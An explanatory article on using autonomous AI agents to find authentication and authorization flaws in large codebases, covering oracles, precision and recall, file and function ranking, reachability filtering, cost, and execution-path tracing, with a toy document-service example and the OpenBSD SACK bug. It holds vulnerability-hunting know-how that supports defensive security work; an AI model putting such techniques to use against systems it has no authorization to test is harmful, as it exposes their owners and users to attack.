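# Autonomous AI review of large codebases for authentication flaws

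## What an authentication flaw is and why it is hard to find

An authentication flaw, as most people loosely use the phrase, is a defect in a program that lets in someone who should be kept out, or lets someone do something they have no right to do. Security engineers have long looked for such defects by reading source code, running the program and using automated tools. Since about 2024 they have also used agents, which are large language models that plan their own steps and use tools such as code search, a shell or a debugger. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, describe an agent's work as a loop in which it observes the current state of the task, chooses an action, carries it out, and reasons over the result before choosing the next. Flaws can be hard to find because a codebase may run to millions of lines, and the defect may be a single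 missing line.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

The phrase "authentication flaw" loosely covers failures in two checks that engineers distinguish. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that party may perform this action on this object. At a hotel, the clerk authenticates a guest by checking a passport, and the lock on a room door authorizes entry by opening only for the right card. Checking passports more carefully would not fix a lock that opens for every card, and stronger authentication likewise does not fix broken authorization.

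A principal is the user, service or key on whose authority a request is made. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder call the principal the unit of accountability in a computer system. A session is a continuing interaction between a user and a service. The *Glossary* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as beginning with an authentication event and ending with a termination event. To save the user from entering a password for every request, the service issues a secret at login, and the user's browser presents it with each later request. NIST requires sessions to be based on possession of such a secret. A token is a piece of data that serves as this kind of proof. Many are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, as a key card does.

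A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. MITRE, the US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes it as a line through the program, with untrusted data on one side and data assumed to be trustworthy on the other. An execution path is one sequence of steps that a program can take from an input to an effect. Each yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, so twenty in a row allow 2^20, a little over a million. An invariant is a rule that must hold whenever the program runs. In the hotel, one invariant is that no card opens another guest's room. Software has many such rules, and often nobody has written them down.

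MITRE's *CWE-862*, the catalogue entry on missing authorization, gives the example of a bulletin board whose users send each other private messages. The program checks the username and password and exits if they are wrong. It then displays whichever message the user requests, without checking that it is addressed to them. Authentication works, but any registered user can read everyone's messages. The fix is to check that the message's "to" field matches the logged-in user's name.

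Mistakes like this are common. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks "broken access control", the usual name for authorization failures, first in *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025). Authentication failures rank seventh, and OWASP thinks standard login frameworks are helping there. Those frameworks don't include an application's rules about who may read what. On average, 3.73% of the applications in OWASP's data had at least one weakness from the top category. That figure is probably too low, since OWASP warns that its data largely reflects what the industry can test for automatically. Missing authorization also rose from ninth to fourth in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). These flaws can do considerable damage. *ABSENTIA* (2026) recounts how, in November 2025, an access-control flaw at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning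 conference, revealed the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for each of over 10,000 submitted papers.

### Three tiers of flaw

*Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu et al., 2026) sorts software flaws into three tiers by how specific the broken rule is to one application.

The lowest tier of rules concerns the language runtime, which manages a program's memory and threads. Violations of these rules are mostly memory-safety flaws. For example, a program that writes past the end of a block of memory breaks one of these rules, whether it is a web browser or a payroll system.

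The middle tier concerns generic system components such as databases, file systems and command shells. It includes SQL injection, in which text from a visitor reaches the database as part of a command when it should only be data.

The top tier is application policy, the rules that one application sets for its own users, resources and workflows. A flaw in this tier is a business-logic flaw, which is one kind of logic flaw. Code with a logic flaw runs without error but breaks a rule the system is meant to keep. The bulletin board has a business-logic flaw because the rule restricting a message to its addressee comes from the board's purpose, not from the programming language or the file system. The same code could be correct for a board of public notices.

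A flaw in any of the tiers can let strangers in. A login form open to SQL injection will admit them, and a memory error that overwrites the record of who is an administrator may too. But the typical missing permission check is in the top tier, and finding it takes a different kind of search. *ABSENTIA* compares this flaw with SQL injection. Injection violates the same property in every application, so a tool can trace data from visitor to database using rules written once for each language. Broken access control has no such flow to trace, since the defect is a relation between a principal and a resource, and only the application determines which relations are allowed.

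### Why nothing goes off

Testers call an automatic check for whether an input has triggered a flaw an oracle. Memory errors have a fairly good oracle because they often crash the program. For injection, a tool can check whether the visitor's text changed the structure of the database command. Both oracles work across applications.

A flaw in Graylog, a log management application, shows why business-logic flaws have no such general oracle. The flaw affected versions 6.2.0 to 6.2.3 and has since been fixed. Users with the low-privilege Reader role were supposed to be able to create access tokens only for their own accounts. Each request named the account that would own the new token. The code checked whether the caller could create tokens, but not whether the caller could create them for that account. A Reader could therefore obtain a token with an administrator's authority. As Yang and colleagues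 point out, the application returned the same successful response to forbidden requests as to permitted ones, with no crash or error code. The requests differed only in whether the named owner was the caller.

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people quickly detect when a mechanism wrongly refuses access but can miss when it wrongly allows access, because in normal use they rarely try to reach what they should not. One of their design principles, complete mediation, requires a check of authority on every access to every object. This is about as close to a universal rule as the top tier gets, and it gives a reviewer something to look for. It would have been of limited help with Graylog, which had a check, but the wrong one. They also describe security as a negative requirement, meaning that the system must prevent *all* unauthorized use. Proving that it does requires showing that every possible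 threat has been anticipated.

Some testing tools use a partial oracle. They compare the responses that different users receive, because an outsider who gets much the same page as the owner has probably seen something private. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) notes that oracles based on similar responses catch only unauthorized reads. A newer tool, BACScan, also detects unauthorized writes by inferring how one operation depends on another. For known flaws, Yang and colleagues built an exact oracle for each case in AnonVul, their benchmark for agents. They used specifications that human reviewers had verified against the public advisory and the patch, neither of which is available for an unknown flaw.

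### What fuzzers, static analysers and reviewers can see

A fuzzer runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes or other signs of trouble. A static analyser examines the source code without running it and looks for patterns described by its rules. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University describes both as relying on brute force or heuristic approximation. These methods are hard to avoid because the number of program states grows exponentially, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm, including a language model, can decide non-trivial properties of arbitrary programs.

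A fuzzer could reach the code path with a missing permission check and still not detect the flaw. It could send the forbidden Graylog request, receive a success response, and move on to the next input without recording anything.

Static analysers have difficulty finding flaws that depend on who is meant to have access. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents on a user's own machine, found that rules worked well where the eventual patch added or moved a named operation, because a rule can test for that operation's absence. They worked poorly where correctness depended on an intended access policy or on who owned a resource. In those cases the vulnerable code is "indistinguishable from correct code unless an auditor supplies the missing intent". MITRE warns that reporting every route without a permission check produces false alarms, since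 some functions are open to everyone by design, and that analysers also have difficulty recognising authorization schemes that developers built themselves.

Some static analysers try to infer the intended rule from the code, because web applications seldom ship with an explicit access-control specification. *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) surveys several of them. RoleCast compares what the code does for different roles. MACE checks whether a database query has the same authorization context on every path that leads to it. BolaRay uses the database queries in PHP applications to derive a model of which users may access which objects. These detectors are precise as long as their model of the application's data layer is correct. Those that look for inconsistency also need the developers to have implemented the check correctly somewhere. If every route lacks the check, the code is consistent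 and the tool reports nothing.

In human code review, the oldest method, a person reads the source, works out what the application is for and who should be able to do what, and checks the code against that understanding. MITRE rates manual analysis as moderately effective at detecting missing authorization and automated static analysis as having limited effectiveness, but cautions that reviewers may not cover enough of the code in the time they have. Automated testing of a running application can list the interfaces that require no authorization, but a person still has to determine which of them break a business rule.

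*ABSENTIA* calls checking authorization from source "a reading task", which is why agents could help. A language model can use function names, comments, documentation and neighbouring routes to propose what the intended rule was. A conventional fuzzer cannot do this. However, the model may propose the wrong rule or none at all. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the most common reason agents failed was that they had not inferred the relevant business or authorization rule.

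### Precision, recall and an unknown denominator

Two ratios describe how well any of these methods performs:

- precision = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws reported
- recall = real flaws reported ÷ all flaws present

Suppose a codebase contains 20 flaws and a tool reports 10, of which 8 are real. Its precision is 8/10, or 80%, and its recall is 8/20, or 40%. Raising one can lower the other. A tool that reports every route in the program has excellent recall but produces too many false reports to be useful. If it reports only one flaw that is certain to be real, its precision is perfect, but it misses the other 19.

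Researchers can measure precision on real software, at least in principle, by checking each report. Measuring recall also requires the total number of flaws. The example used a made-up total of 20, but nobody knows the total for a real codebase, because it includes any flaws that every search has missed. For this reason, *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the published evidence on language models in vulnerability research, uses precision as its measure of correctness. Researchers can compute recall against a set of known flaws, but the result covers only flaws that someone has found. That set may be especially incomplete for missing permission checks, because they don't cause crashes that would later reveal them.

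### From assistant to unattended search

Language models have a short history in this work, and the percentages given here all measure precision, the share of reported flaws that were judged genuine. In 2024, according to Lbath and colleagues, models mostly performed single steps inside pipelines that humans had designed, such as writing the small programs a fuzzer needs to reach its target or drafting a fix for a scanner's alert. The first agents able to plan a whole search appeared that year, and Google's Big Sleep reported zero-days (flaws not previously known to the software's developers) in real-world code. People still prepared each target for such agents or stepped in when they got stuck. By May 2025, maintainers had confirmed or fixed 94% of the bugs reported by an agent called RepoAudit. Around June 2025, an agent called XBOW was finding flaws without any human intervention on a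 given target. It reported them to companies' bug-bounty programs on the platform HackerOne, which judged 72% of its 886 closed reports to be genuine. By August, 97% of the zero-days reported by an unattended system for Android apps had been confirmed. In May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview extended this to code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years, and independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed.

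## Deciding which parts of the codebase to examine

The simplest approach is to give the model the whole repository, meaning all of a project's source files, and ask where the access checks fail. That may be enough for a small program, but a large one may not fit in the model's context window. Models also reason less well over very long inputs, and the cost of processing them adds up.

### Why not give the model everything?

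A context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which here means short pieces of text, not login tokens. Anthropic lists a window of 1 million tokens for its current models, and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026) lists up to 922,000 tokens of input for OpenAI's. If a line of code averages ten tokens, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines, or one-twentieth of a two-million-line codebase.

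Even when the code fits in the context window, the model may not use it well. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 real bugs from open-source projects. Each model got one attempt at a fix, with a 64,000-token input that included every file it needed to change. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B fixed 7% of the bugs and GPT-5-nano fixed none. When GPT-5-nano worked as an agent, opening files as it went, it fixed 31%, and its runs generally stayed under 20,000 to 30,000 tokens. Both models are small, and some of their failures were badly formatted patches, which reveal little about whether they understood the code. But larger models also did poorly on a similar test in LongCodeBench, a 2025 benchmark the paper cites, where the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 22% of the tasks.

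Finding the right files is only part of the difficulty. *RepoReasoner* (2026) gave models exactly the code that each question depended on, and even the large DeepSeek-R1 hit a performance ceiling when it had to reason across files. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that answering questions about long stretches of code "remains far from solved". Both tested models that are now old, and newer ones do much better. On GraphWalks, a test of searching through inputs of 256,000 to 1 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.7% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 80%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Models are improving quickly, but one that scores 80% could still easily overlook a single missing line of code.

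Extra code can make detection worse on shorter inputs as well. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) tested whether models detect flaws better when they also see code from related functions, and found no consistent improvement. In one set of 12 comparisons, only three differences were statistically significant, and all three favoured less context. By contrast, context helped a great deal in *Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system of the same name that looks for logic flaws in C and C++ code. With Claude Opus 4.7, the system found 20 of 35 known flaws. It found only 13 without the definitions and called functions that surround each piece of code, and 11 without a summary of the application's users, protected resources and trust boundaries. The two results are compatible if the benefit depends on which extra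 code the model sees, in which case choosing that code is part of the search.

Cost is a weaker objection to reading the whole codebase than it used to be. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading the two-million-line codebase once would cost about $160. But an agent sends its accumulated context back to the model at every step. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for text it has already stored, yet a hundred steps with a full context window would still cost about $28 before any output, or about $560 for all twenty windows. Very long requests can also carry a surcharge. For GPT-6.2 Astra, TrustList reports that the input price doubles from $8 to $16 per million tokens on any request with more than 272,000 input tokens. One 900,000-token request would therefore cost $14.40, while four requests of 225,000 tokens would cost $7.20 in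 total.

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu and Chen, 2026) examined 200 runs in which four agents looked for crash-causing flaws in C and C++ projects. Average use ranged from about 1.0 million to 14.5 million tokens per task, depending on the agent and its tools. Locating and understanding code took 43.1% of all tokens, more than any other activity, even though each task told the agent where outside input entered the program. Spending more did not reliably produce better results. With the same underlying model, OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58, while Cybench solved five for $49.34.

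### Ranking files and functions

Anthropic divided the work by file when it tested Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness that puts the program and its source code in an isolated container and prompts the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. Beforehand, a model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses raw data from the internet or handles user authentication might get a 5. Each agent takes a different file, starting with the highest-rated, so many agents can work in parallel and are less likely to report the same bug hundreds of times.

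An agent can usually read beyond its assigned file. In one prompt from *Antiproof* (2026), the agent is told to find all the vulnerabilities in one named file and that it may read others for context. But the agent needs some reason to open them. For example, one file might issue password-reset codes and another accept them. Each file may look correct alone, and the agents assigned to them may both fail to check that a reset code works only for the user it was issued to.

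The ratings can mislead too. A file of constants might be rated low but contain the list of pages that need no login, and a search that starts with the highest-rated files may exhaust its budget before reaching it. The bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are mostly memory-safety flaws, and code that handles raw input is an obvious place to look for those. A missing permission check can be in any file that serves a request, so their success is weak evidence that the ratings would work for authorization.

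Anthropic has since added more planning. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a harness that helps the model map the codebase before it starts a group of scanning agents. A separate tool builds a threat model, which describes what attackers might target, and uses it to set priorities. By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview.

Antaeus ranks functions, the named blocks of code that make up a program, instead of whole files. It first uses keywords to discard functions that seem unrelated to security. It then reduces each remaining function to its signature (its name, inputs and type of output) and the names of the functions it calls. A model can look over far more of a repository in this form, and it ranks the functions by how relevant they seem. Antaeus made one pass for access-control flaws and another for information leaks. The two passes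 together cut 186,859 functions to 6,112, a roughly 31-fold reduction, and kept every function known to be vulnerable. This is good evidence that a filter can use little compute and still keep the vulnerable functions. But the test covered only 35 flaws, and the filter could discard a vulnerable function with an uninformative name.

The ranked list also helped some ordinary agents. An agent running Opus 4.7 found 5 of the 35 flaws on its own and 13 with the list. With Opus 4.8 the number rose only from 7 to 9, and OpenAI's Codex found none either way. Armillotta and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between the agents and Antaeus to coverage, because Antaeus examines every function on the list, whereas the agents picked some and stopped early. Examining every function also produced more false reports, about 1,732 across the 35 repositories compared with 410 for the Opus 4.7 agent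 without the list.

### Keeping only the code that outsiders can reach

OpenAnt, an open-source tool, discards code that outside input cannot reach. It works in six stages, each of which leaves less for the next to process. Korda and Evron ran it on eight open-source projects in several programming languages (*OpenAnt*, 2026).

| Stage | What happens | Left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Parsing | The tool extracts every function and records which functions call which | 64,132 |
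| 2. Reachability | It keeps the functions that outside input can reach | 2,281 |
| 3. Exposure | A model keeps the code it considers exploitable from outside | 586 |
| 4. Detection | A stronger model looks for flaws | 376 |
| 5. Attacker simulation | The model tries to work out a realistic attack | 190 |
| 6. Dynamic testing | An automatically written test tries to reproduce the flaw | 144 |

OpenAnt's first two stages use no language model, so they take little compute. OpenAnt looks for entry points, the functions that accept input from outside, such as those that handle web requests, and recognises them by the labels and conventions that web frameworks use. From each entry point it follows the calls to other functions, then the calls those functions make, and marks every function it reaches. Each marked function becomes a unit, which contains the function and the code it calls, by default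 to a depth of three levels. The model can then read the unit without loading the rest of the repository.

In the third stage, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 searches for callers, traces how input arrives, and sorts the units into four classes: code that an outsider could exploit, unsafe code that user input doesn't reach, security controls, and code unrelated to security. Only the first class goes on to detection, where Claude Opus 4 works out what the code does, where its input comes from and what could go wrong. In the fifth stage, the model plays a remote attacker who has a browser but no administrator's password. It must try several approaches, and an attack counts only if it harms someone other than the attacker. The last stage runs a generated test in a sealed container.

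The whole evaluation cost $1,461.25, and the third stage accounted for 72.9% of that. Korda and Evron estimate that it would have cost about $23,700 without the reachability filter. The 190 findings that remained after the fifth stage include 29 cases of missing authorization and 6 cases in which an interface required no login or let an attacker bypass it.

OpenAnt's filters suit some access-control flaws better than others. A web route that lacks a permission check is an entry point, so the second stage should keep it. But the third stage treats authentication code as a security control and does not pass it on as a separate unit. OpenAnt would then examine a faulty login check properly only if it were also part of another unit. OpenAnt is also meant for flaws in which outside input reaches a dangerous operation. Korda and Evron say that flaws arising only from interactions across several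 subsystems are outside its scope.

Nobody knows how many flaws were in the 61,851 functions that the second stage removed. A call graph built from source text can miss calls that a framework sets up while the program runs. Libraries and frameworks are also difficult because requests often reach them through applications that other people wrote. This may be part of why OpenAnt kept only 89 of the 13,818 functions in Rails, a framework for building web applications.

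### Scanning by feature

WorkOS sells login and user-management services to other software companies, and it divides its code by what the code does for customers. WorkOS's *A prompt that finds deep logic bugs* (2026) describes a catalogue of 24 products with around 150 features. Single sign-on, for example, is a product whose features include certificate renewal and automatic account creation at first login. A component called the Scan Director starts a fixed number of scans each day and chooses an area for each one. Every scan looks for the single most severe exploitable bug in its area.

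Some scans cover one feature, and others cover a whole product to find weaknesses where its features meet. Others cover newly changed code or code missing from the catalogue. Each scan records which flows it examined and which threats it considered, and the next scan of that area receives this history along with any open findings. The Scan Director prioritizes the areas that have gone longest without a scan. It returns to every feature at least once a month, and to changed or uncatalogued code several times a day. Between March and July 2026, the system ran over a thousand scans and produced dozens of worthwhile findings. WorkOS notes that some of the best came right after it improved how it distributed the scans.

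WorkOS engineers can see which features have gone unexamined more easily than they could from a list of files. However, the record depends on the model's own account of what it examined, and a scan can miss a flaw in a flow it examines. People also have to keep the catalogue complete, so WorkOS scans the code outside it as well.

### Flaws that lie between the pieces

Any division of a codebase risks separating the facts that together reveal a flaw. In 2020, a function for changing a timeout in libvirt, a tool for managing virtual machines, lacked the check that rejects users with read-only access. Each line of the function was correct, and a reader could recognise the flaw, since fixed, only by knowing that comparable functions elsewhere in libvirt had the check. Antaeus found it only when the model also had the summary of the whole repository. A login flaw that WorkOS found in its own product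 also depended on code in three different parts of the codebase, and none of the three pieces looked wrong in isolation.

Checking every combination of features is rarely practical. WorkOS's 150 features form 11,175 pairs. If the features were spread evenly over the 24 products, product-level scans could catch bad interactions in under 4% of those pairs, because the rest would span two products. Most of the pairs that span products are probably unrelated, but scanning each one would take about ten times as many scans as WorkOS ran in its first months. Scanning pairs could also miss flaws that involve three pieces, like the one in WorkOS's login flow.

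*DREA* (2026) describes a system in which a strong model forms a hypothesis about a possible flaw and directs the investigation, while a cheaper model fetches the code needed to test it from anywhere in the repository. The search can therefore cross files instead of being confined to fixed pieces of the codebase, without the expense of having the strong model read everything. The system still depends on the strong model to form a hypothesis first.

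### How many runs are enough?

Language models vary from one run to the next, so a second search of the same code can find what the first one missed. Suppose that a single run finds a particular flaw with probability p, and that the runs are independent. The chance that at least one of n runs finds it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each run independently has a probability p of 0.1 of finding the flaw, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so ten runs find it about 65% of the time. Reaching 90% takes 22 runs, and 99% takes 44.

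In practice, runs generally share a model, a prompt and a file ranking, so they tend to miss the same things and do not fail independently. If the ranking excludes the vulnerable file and nothing else leads the agents to it, more runs won't find the flaw.

The results for Antaeus show how large the effect can be. Armillotta and colleagues ran their evaluation three times. With Opus 4.7, Antaeus found 14 of the 35 flaws in all three runs, 6 in one or two, and 15 in none. On average, a run found about half the flaws. If every flaw had been equally easy to find and the runs had been independent, about 4 flaws would have turned up in all three runs, 26 in one or two, and 4 or 5 in none.

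A failed run is therefore evidence that any remaining flaw is hard for that system to find, and that further runs will find fewer flaws than the formula predicts. If half of all flaws have a 0.2 chance of discovery in each run and the other half have no chance, the average is still 0.1, but ten runs find about 45% of the flaws instead of 65%. Twenty-two runs find just under 50%, and no number of runs finds more than half.

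Changing something between runs can be more useful than repeating the same run. When Armillotta and colleagues replaced Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.4, Antaeus found 14 flaws instead of 20, but two of the 14 were flaws it had missed in all three runs with Opus 4.7. It found both in every run with GPT-5.4. WorkOS varies its scans by giving each one information about what earlier scans covered. It also alternates between its method for deep logic flaws and a broader sweep for more conventional ones.

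### What a search costs

Carlini and colleagues ran their harness about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, at a total cost of under $20,000. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that let a remote attacker crash a machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but they caution that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight". Nobody could have known beforehand which run would find the flaw, so the cost of finding it should include the other runs too.

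Attributing the full $20,000 to that one flaw would also be misleading, because the campaign produced several dozen other findings. If there were forty findings in total, the average cost would be about $500, though they were not equally important. A similar campaign on FFmpeg, a widely used video library, took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

The cost per flaw also depends heavily on the code. OpenAnt's analysis of OpenSSL, a mature cryptographic library, cost $442.66, and three findings survived the simulated attack, at about $148 each. Its analysis of Flowise, a newer platform for building applications around language models, cost $229.09, and 85 findings survived, at under $3 each. A low average cost can mean that a method finds only the easy flaws. Opus 4.7, given one function at a time with no other context, found 9 of the 35 known flaws at about $4 each, while Antaeus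 found 20 at about $27 each.

These figures exclude the time people spend checking the reports. WorkOS found that scans were relatively inexpensive to run but careful review was not. Rejecting Antaeus's 1,732 false reports at ten minutes each would take a reviewer about 290 hours. At $60 an hour, that would cost over $17,000, compared with roughly $530 for the model.

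## Following execution paths through the code

Once an agent has chosen some code to examine, it has to work out what a request can do there. Reading one function is rarely enough, because the permission check may run earlier, in code that several routes share, or it may be missing from just one of the routes that lead to the function. The agent therefore traces execution from where a request enters the program to the data it reads or changes, noting what must be true at each step for the request to continue.

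The example here is an invented document-sharing service whose code fits on a page. Each document belongs to a workspace, and only current members of that workspace may download it. Most users log in and download documents in a browser. Programs can download them with an API key, a secret that a user creates to let a program act on their behalf. An old feature also lets a member create an export link for a document and open the link later without logging in.

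### Three routes to one file

This pseudocode covers all three ways to download a document. It leaves out errors such as a document that doesn't exist.

```
ROUTES
    /documents/{doc_id}       require_session, then download
    /api/documents/{doc_id}   require_api_key, then download
    /export/{code}            export

require_session(request):
    session = find_session(request.cookie)
    if session is missing or expired: stop
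    request.user = session.user

require_api_key(request):
    key = find_key(request.header)
    if key is missing or revoked: stop
    request.user = key.owner

download(request, doc_id):
    doc = load_document(doc_id)
    if request.user is not in doc.workspace.members: stop
    send read_file(doc)

export(request, code):
    link = find_link(code)
    if link is missing: stop
    doc = load_document(link.doc_id)
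    send read_file(doc)
```

Requests made with a browser session or an API key go through `download`, which checks workspace membership, but requests made with an export link go through `export`, which doesn't. Someone who created a link and then left the workspace can still use it to fetch the document.

The flaw is easy to spot in a listing this short. In a real codebase these functions might be in eight different files, and the agent would first have to find the entry points. Applications declare their routes in many ways, so *ABSENTIA* has a model write search expressions for each application. The resulting map lists the function that serves each route, the request values it reads, the checks that run before it and the database queries it leads to. The applications in its benchmark had a median of 220 routes, and one had 999. With the map and a route-by-route audit, the system found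 19 of 30 known flaws, while an unstructured agent using the same model found 3. When the researchers separated the effects of the components, they found that the improvement came from going route by route.

An agent can also work backwards from `read_file`. If it searches the document service for every function that calls `read_file`, it finds both `download` and `export`. An agent that starts at the download page, sees the membership check and moves on may never open `export`.

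Next, the agent follows the calls. Web frameworks often run middleware, code that handles a request before the route's own function does. In the example, `require_session` and `require_api_key` are middleware. An agent that reads only `download` sees no login check and might report one as missing. If it reads only the list of routes, it might assume that `require_session` also checks membership.

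The agent also needs to know where each value comes from. FLINT, the tool that *Suspected Until Inspected* describes, traces each value in a check to the caller's identity, the client's request, a stored record or a constant. In `download`, the client chooses `doc_id`, but `request.user` comes from the service's own record of the session or key, and the list of members comes from the stored document's workspace. The check therefore compares the real caller with the members of the workspace that the document really belongs to. If the developer had instead looked up the members of `request.workspace_id`, the line would look much the same, but the client would choose the workspace, and anyone could pass the check by naming one they belong to.

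Finally, the agent collects the path condition, the set of facts that must all hold for the program to take a given path.

| Route | What must hold for the service to send the file | Can a non-member meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Browser session | The session is valid and its user is a current member | No |
| API key | The key is valid and its owner is a current member | No |
| Export link | The link exists | Yes |

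Let P be the path condition and M the statement that the person making the request is a current member. The agent has to determine whether

P ∧ ¬M

can be true, meaning that the request succeeds and the person is not a member. For a browser session, P includes M, so the two parts contradict each other. For an export link, P says only that the link exists, and this is compatible with the person having left the workspace.

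The function that creates export links, which the listing omits, might also check membership, and an agent could wrongly conclude from this that the links are safe. That check belongs to a different request, perhaps years earlier, and membership can change in between. FLINT accepts a check only if it comes before the access on the same path, acts for the authenticated caller, concerns the object in question, ends the request when it fails, and is strong enough for the operation. For example, a check for read permission is not enough for a write. For a read, the check only has to come before the data leaves the program, so `download` may load the document before it checks membership.

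FLINT divides this work between a model and a conventional program. The model lists the data that a route touches and cites the lines that supposedly protect it. The program then verifies those lines, so the model cannot clear an access by itself. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, compared with 46.7% for the same model auditing the same code alone. The researchers also gave the program 2,926 fabricated claims about checks, and it never cleared an access they knew to be unguarded. This guarantee does not cover accesses that the model fails to list, because the program never examines them.

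### Too many paths to list

The document service has three paths worth drawing, but most programs have far more. If `download` also contained 20 independent yes-or-no branches, for things like the user's language, logging and compression, those branches alone would create 2^20 = 1,048,576 paths. A tool that checked each path in a thousandth of a second would need about 17 minutes for 20 branches and more than 12 days for 30. Programmers call this growth in the number of paths "path explosion", and loops make it worse because every extra repetition adds another path.

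Symbolic execution is the traditional way to explore paths. It runs the program on symbols that stand for any possible input, records the condition at each branch, and uses a solver to determine whether any real input meets all the conditions on a path. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) used the Clang Static Analyzer as a baseline, which applies symbolic execution to track the state of C and C++ programs along feasible paths. The solver gives a definite answer when it can handle the formula, but loops, pointer arithmetic and text of unlimited length are hard to turn into formulas.

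A language model can instead start from a hypothesis, such as that a non-member can obtain a document. It then needs to consider only the branches that can change the user, the document or whether the membership check runs. If 3 of the 20 branches can, 2^3 = 8 paths remain.

In *RepoAudit*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to list the feasible paths through a function that can return a null pointer, a reference that points to nothing. The function comes from sofa-pbrpc, an open-source C++ project. The model skipped a long multi-way branch that didn't affect the pointer, identified two other conditions that contradicted each other, and listed the three remaining paths. The whole project's data-dependence graph, which records how values in one statement affect another, has 160,875 nodes and 360,096 edges.

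When symbolic execution finishes, it has covered every path within its limits. A model may instead skip branches it judges irrelevant, and that judgment can be wrong. For example, a branch labelled `preview` might seem to affect only the display but actually skip the membership check.

Program analysis can do some of the pruning more reliably. *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis* (2026) describes an agent that queries a code property graph, a map of the program's structure, order of execution and data flow. Given a suspicious line, the graph returns a slice containing the code that line depends on. The paper reports that an agent used the graph to audit GGML, a machine-learning library with 8,667 methods and 198,006 calls. The agent still has to choose the line, and a slice around one use of `read_file` would give no information about the other.

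### Two conditions that looked impossible together

Pruning also discards paths whose conditions contradict each other. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found, which has since been fixed, shows how a programmer or an agent could mistakenly discard a path that can execute.

The flaw was in OpenBSD's code for selective acknowledgements (SACK), part of the TCP protocol that carries most internet traffic. TCP numbers the bytes it sends. With SACK, the receiving computer can report that it has a later range of bytes even though an earlier one is missing. OpenBSD keeps a list of the missing ranges, which it calls holes. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code deletes any holes that have been filled and adds one to the end of the list if there is another gap. It does this by attaching the new hole to the last one in the list, so the computer crashes if the list is empty.

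As Carlini and colleagues explain, a crash required a single acknowledgement to delete the only hole and then add another. That path had two conditions:

- the start of the acknowledged range is at or before the start of the hole
- the start of the acknowledged range is after the highest byte acknowledged so far

The hole starts before the highest acknowledged byte. No number can meet both conditions in ordinary arithmetic, so a reader could reasonably dismiss the path.

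TCP sequence numbers have 32 bits and return to zero after the largest value. OpenBSD decided which of two numbers came first by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are less than 2^31 apart, which is half their range.

A twelve-hour clock shows what happens otherwise. Suppose the hole starts at 12 and the highest acknowledged byte is at 2. Going the shorter way round, 7 is five hours before 12 and five hours after 2. So 7 meets both conditions, because it comes before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte.

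Valid acknowledgements never contain a number that far away. OpenBSD checked that the end of each range was within the expected window, but not the start. OpenBSD (2026) released a fix on March 25 that makes the code ignore any range that starts before the oldest unacknowledged byte. The fix also makes the code confirm that the list still contains a hole before adding another. That line already had a comment beside it stating that the last hole was "not NULL", meaning that it existed, but no code had enforced this.

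The fix took three lines, according to heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9*. People had looked closely at this code before. Check Point Research's *TCP SACK Security Issue in OpenBSD CVE-2019-8460* describes a different flaw in it, made public in 2019. Mythos Preview had an advantage over a person who only reads the code, because its harness let it run the software to test for possible flaws, and a crash is easy to recognise.

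Access-control conditions that seem contradictory can both be true in a program. For example, one function may read the database and find that a user has left the workspace, while another reads a copy saved an hour earlier and still treats the user as a member. An agent should therefore test conditions against the way the program computes them.

### Giving the trace a structure

Agents often trace execution paths poorly when they have to handle everything at once. Guo and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the five functions involved in a known null-pointer bug, and it reported that almost all the pointers the code used were null. Adding worked examples to the prompt did not fix this.

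The RepoAudit agent gives a language model one function at a time. Its initiator uses simple pattern matching to find starting points, such as each place where the code sets a pointer to null. An explorer then has the model trace that value along the function's feasible paths and saves the result. If the value leaves the function, the explorer moves to the function that receives it. A validator checks that the steps could occur in the claimed order and has the model look for contradictions between conditions in different functions.

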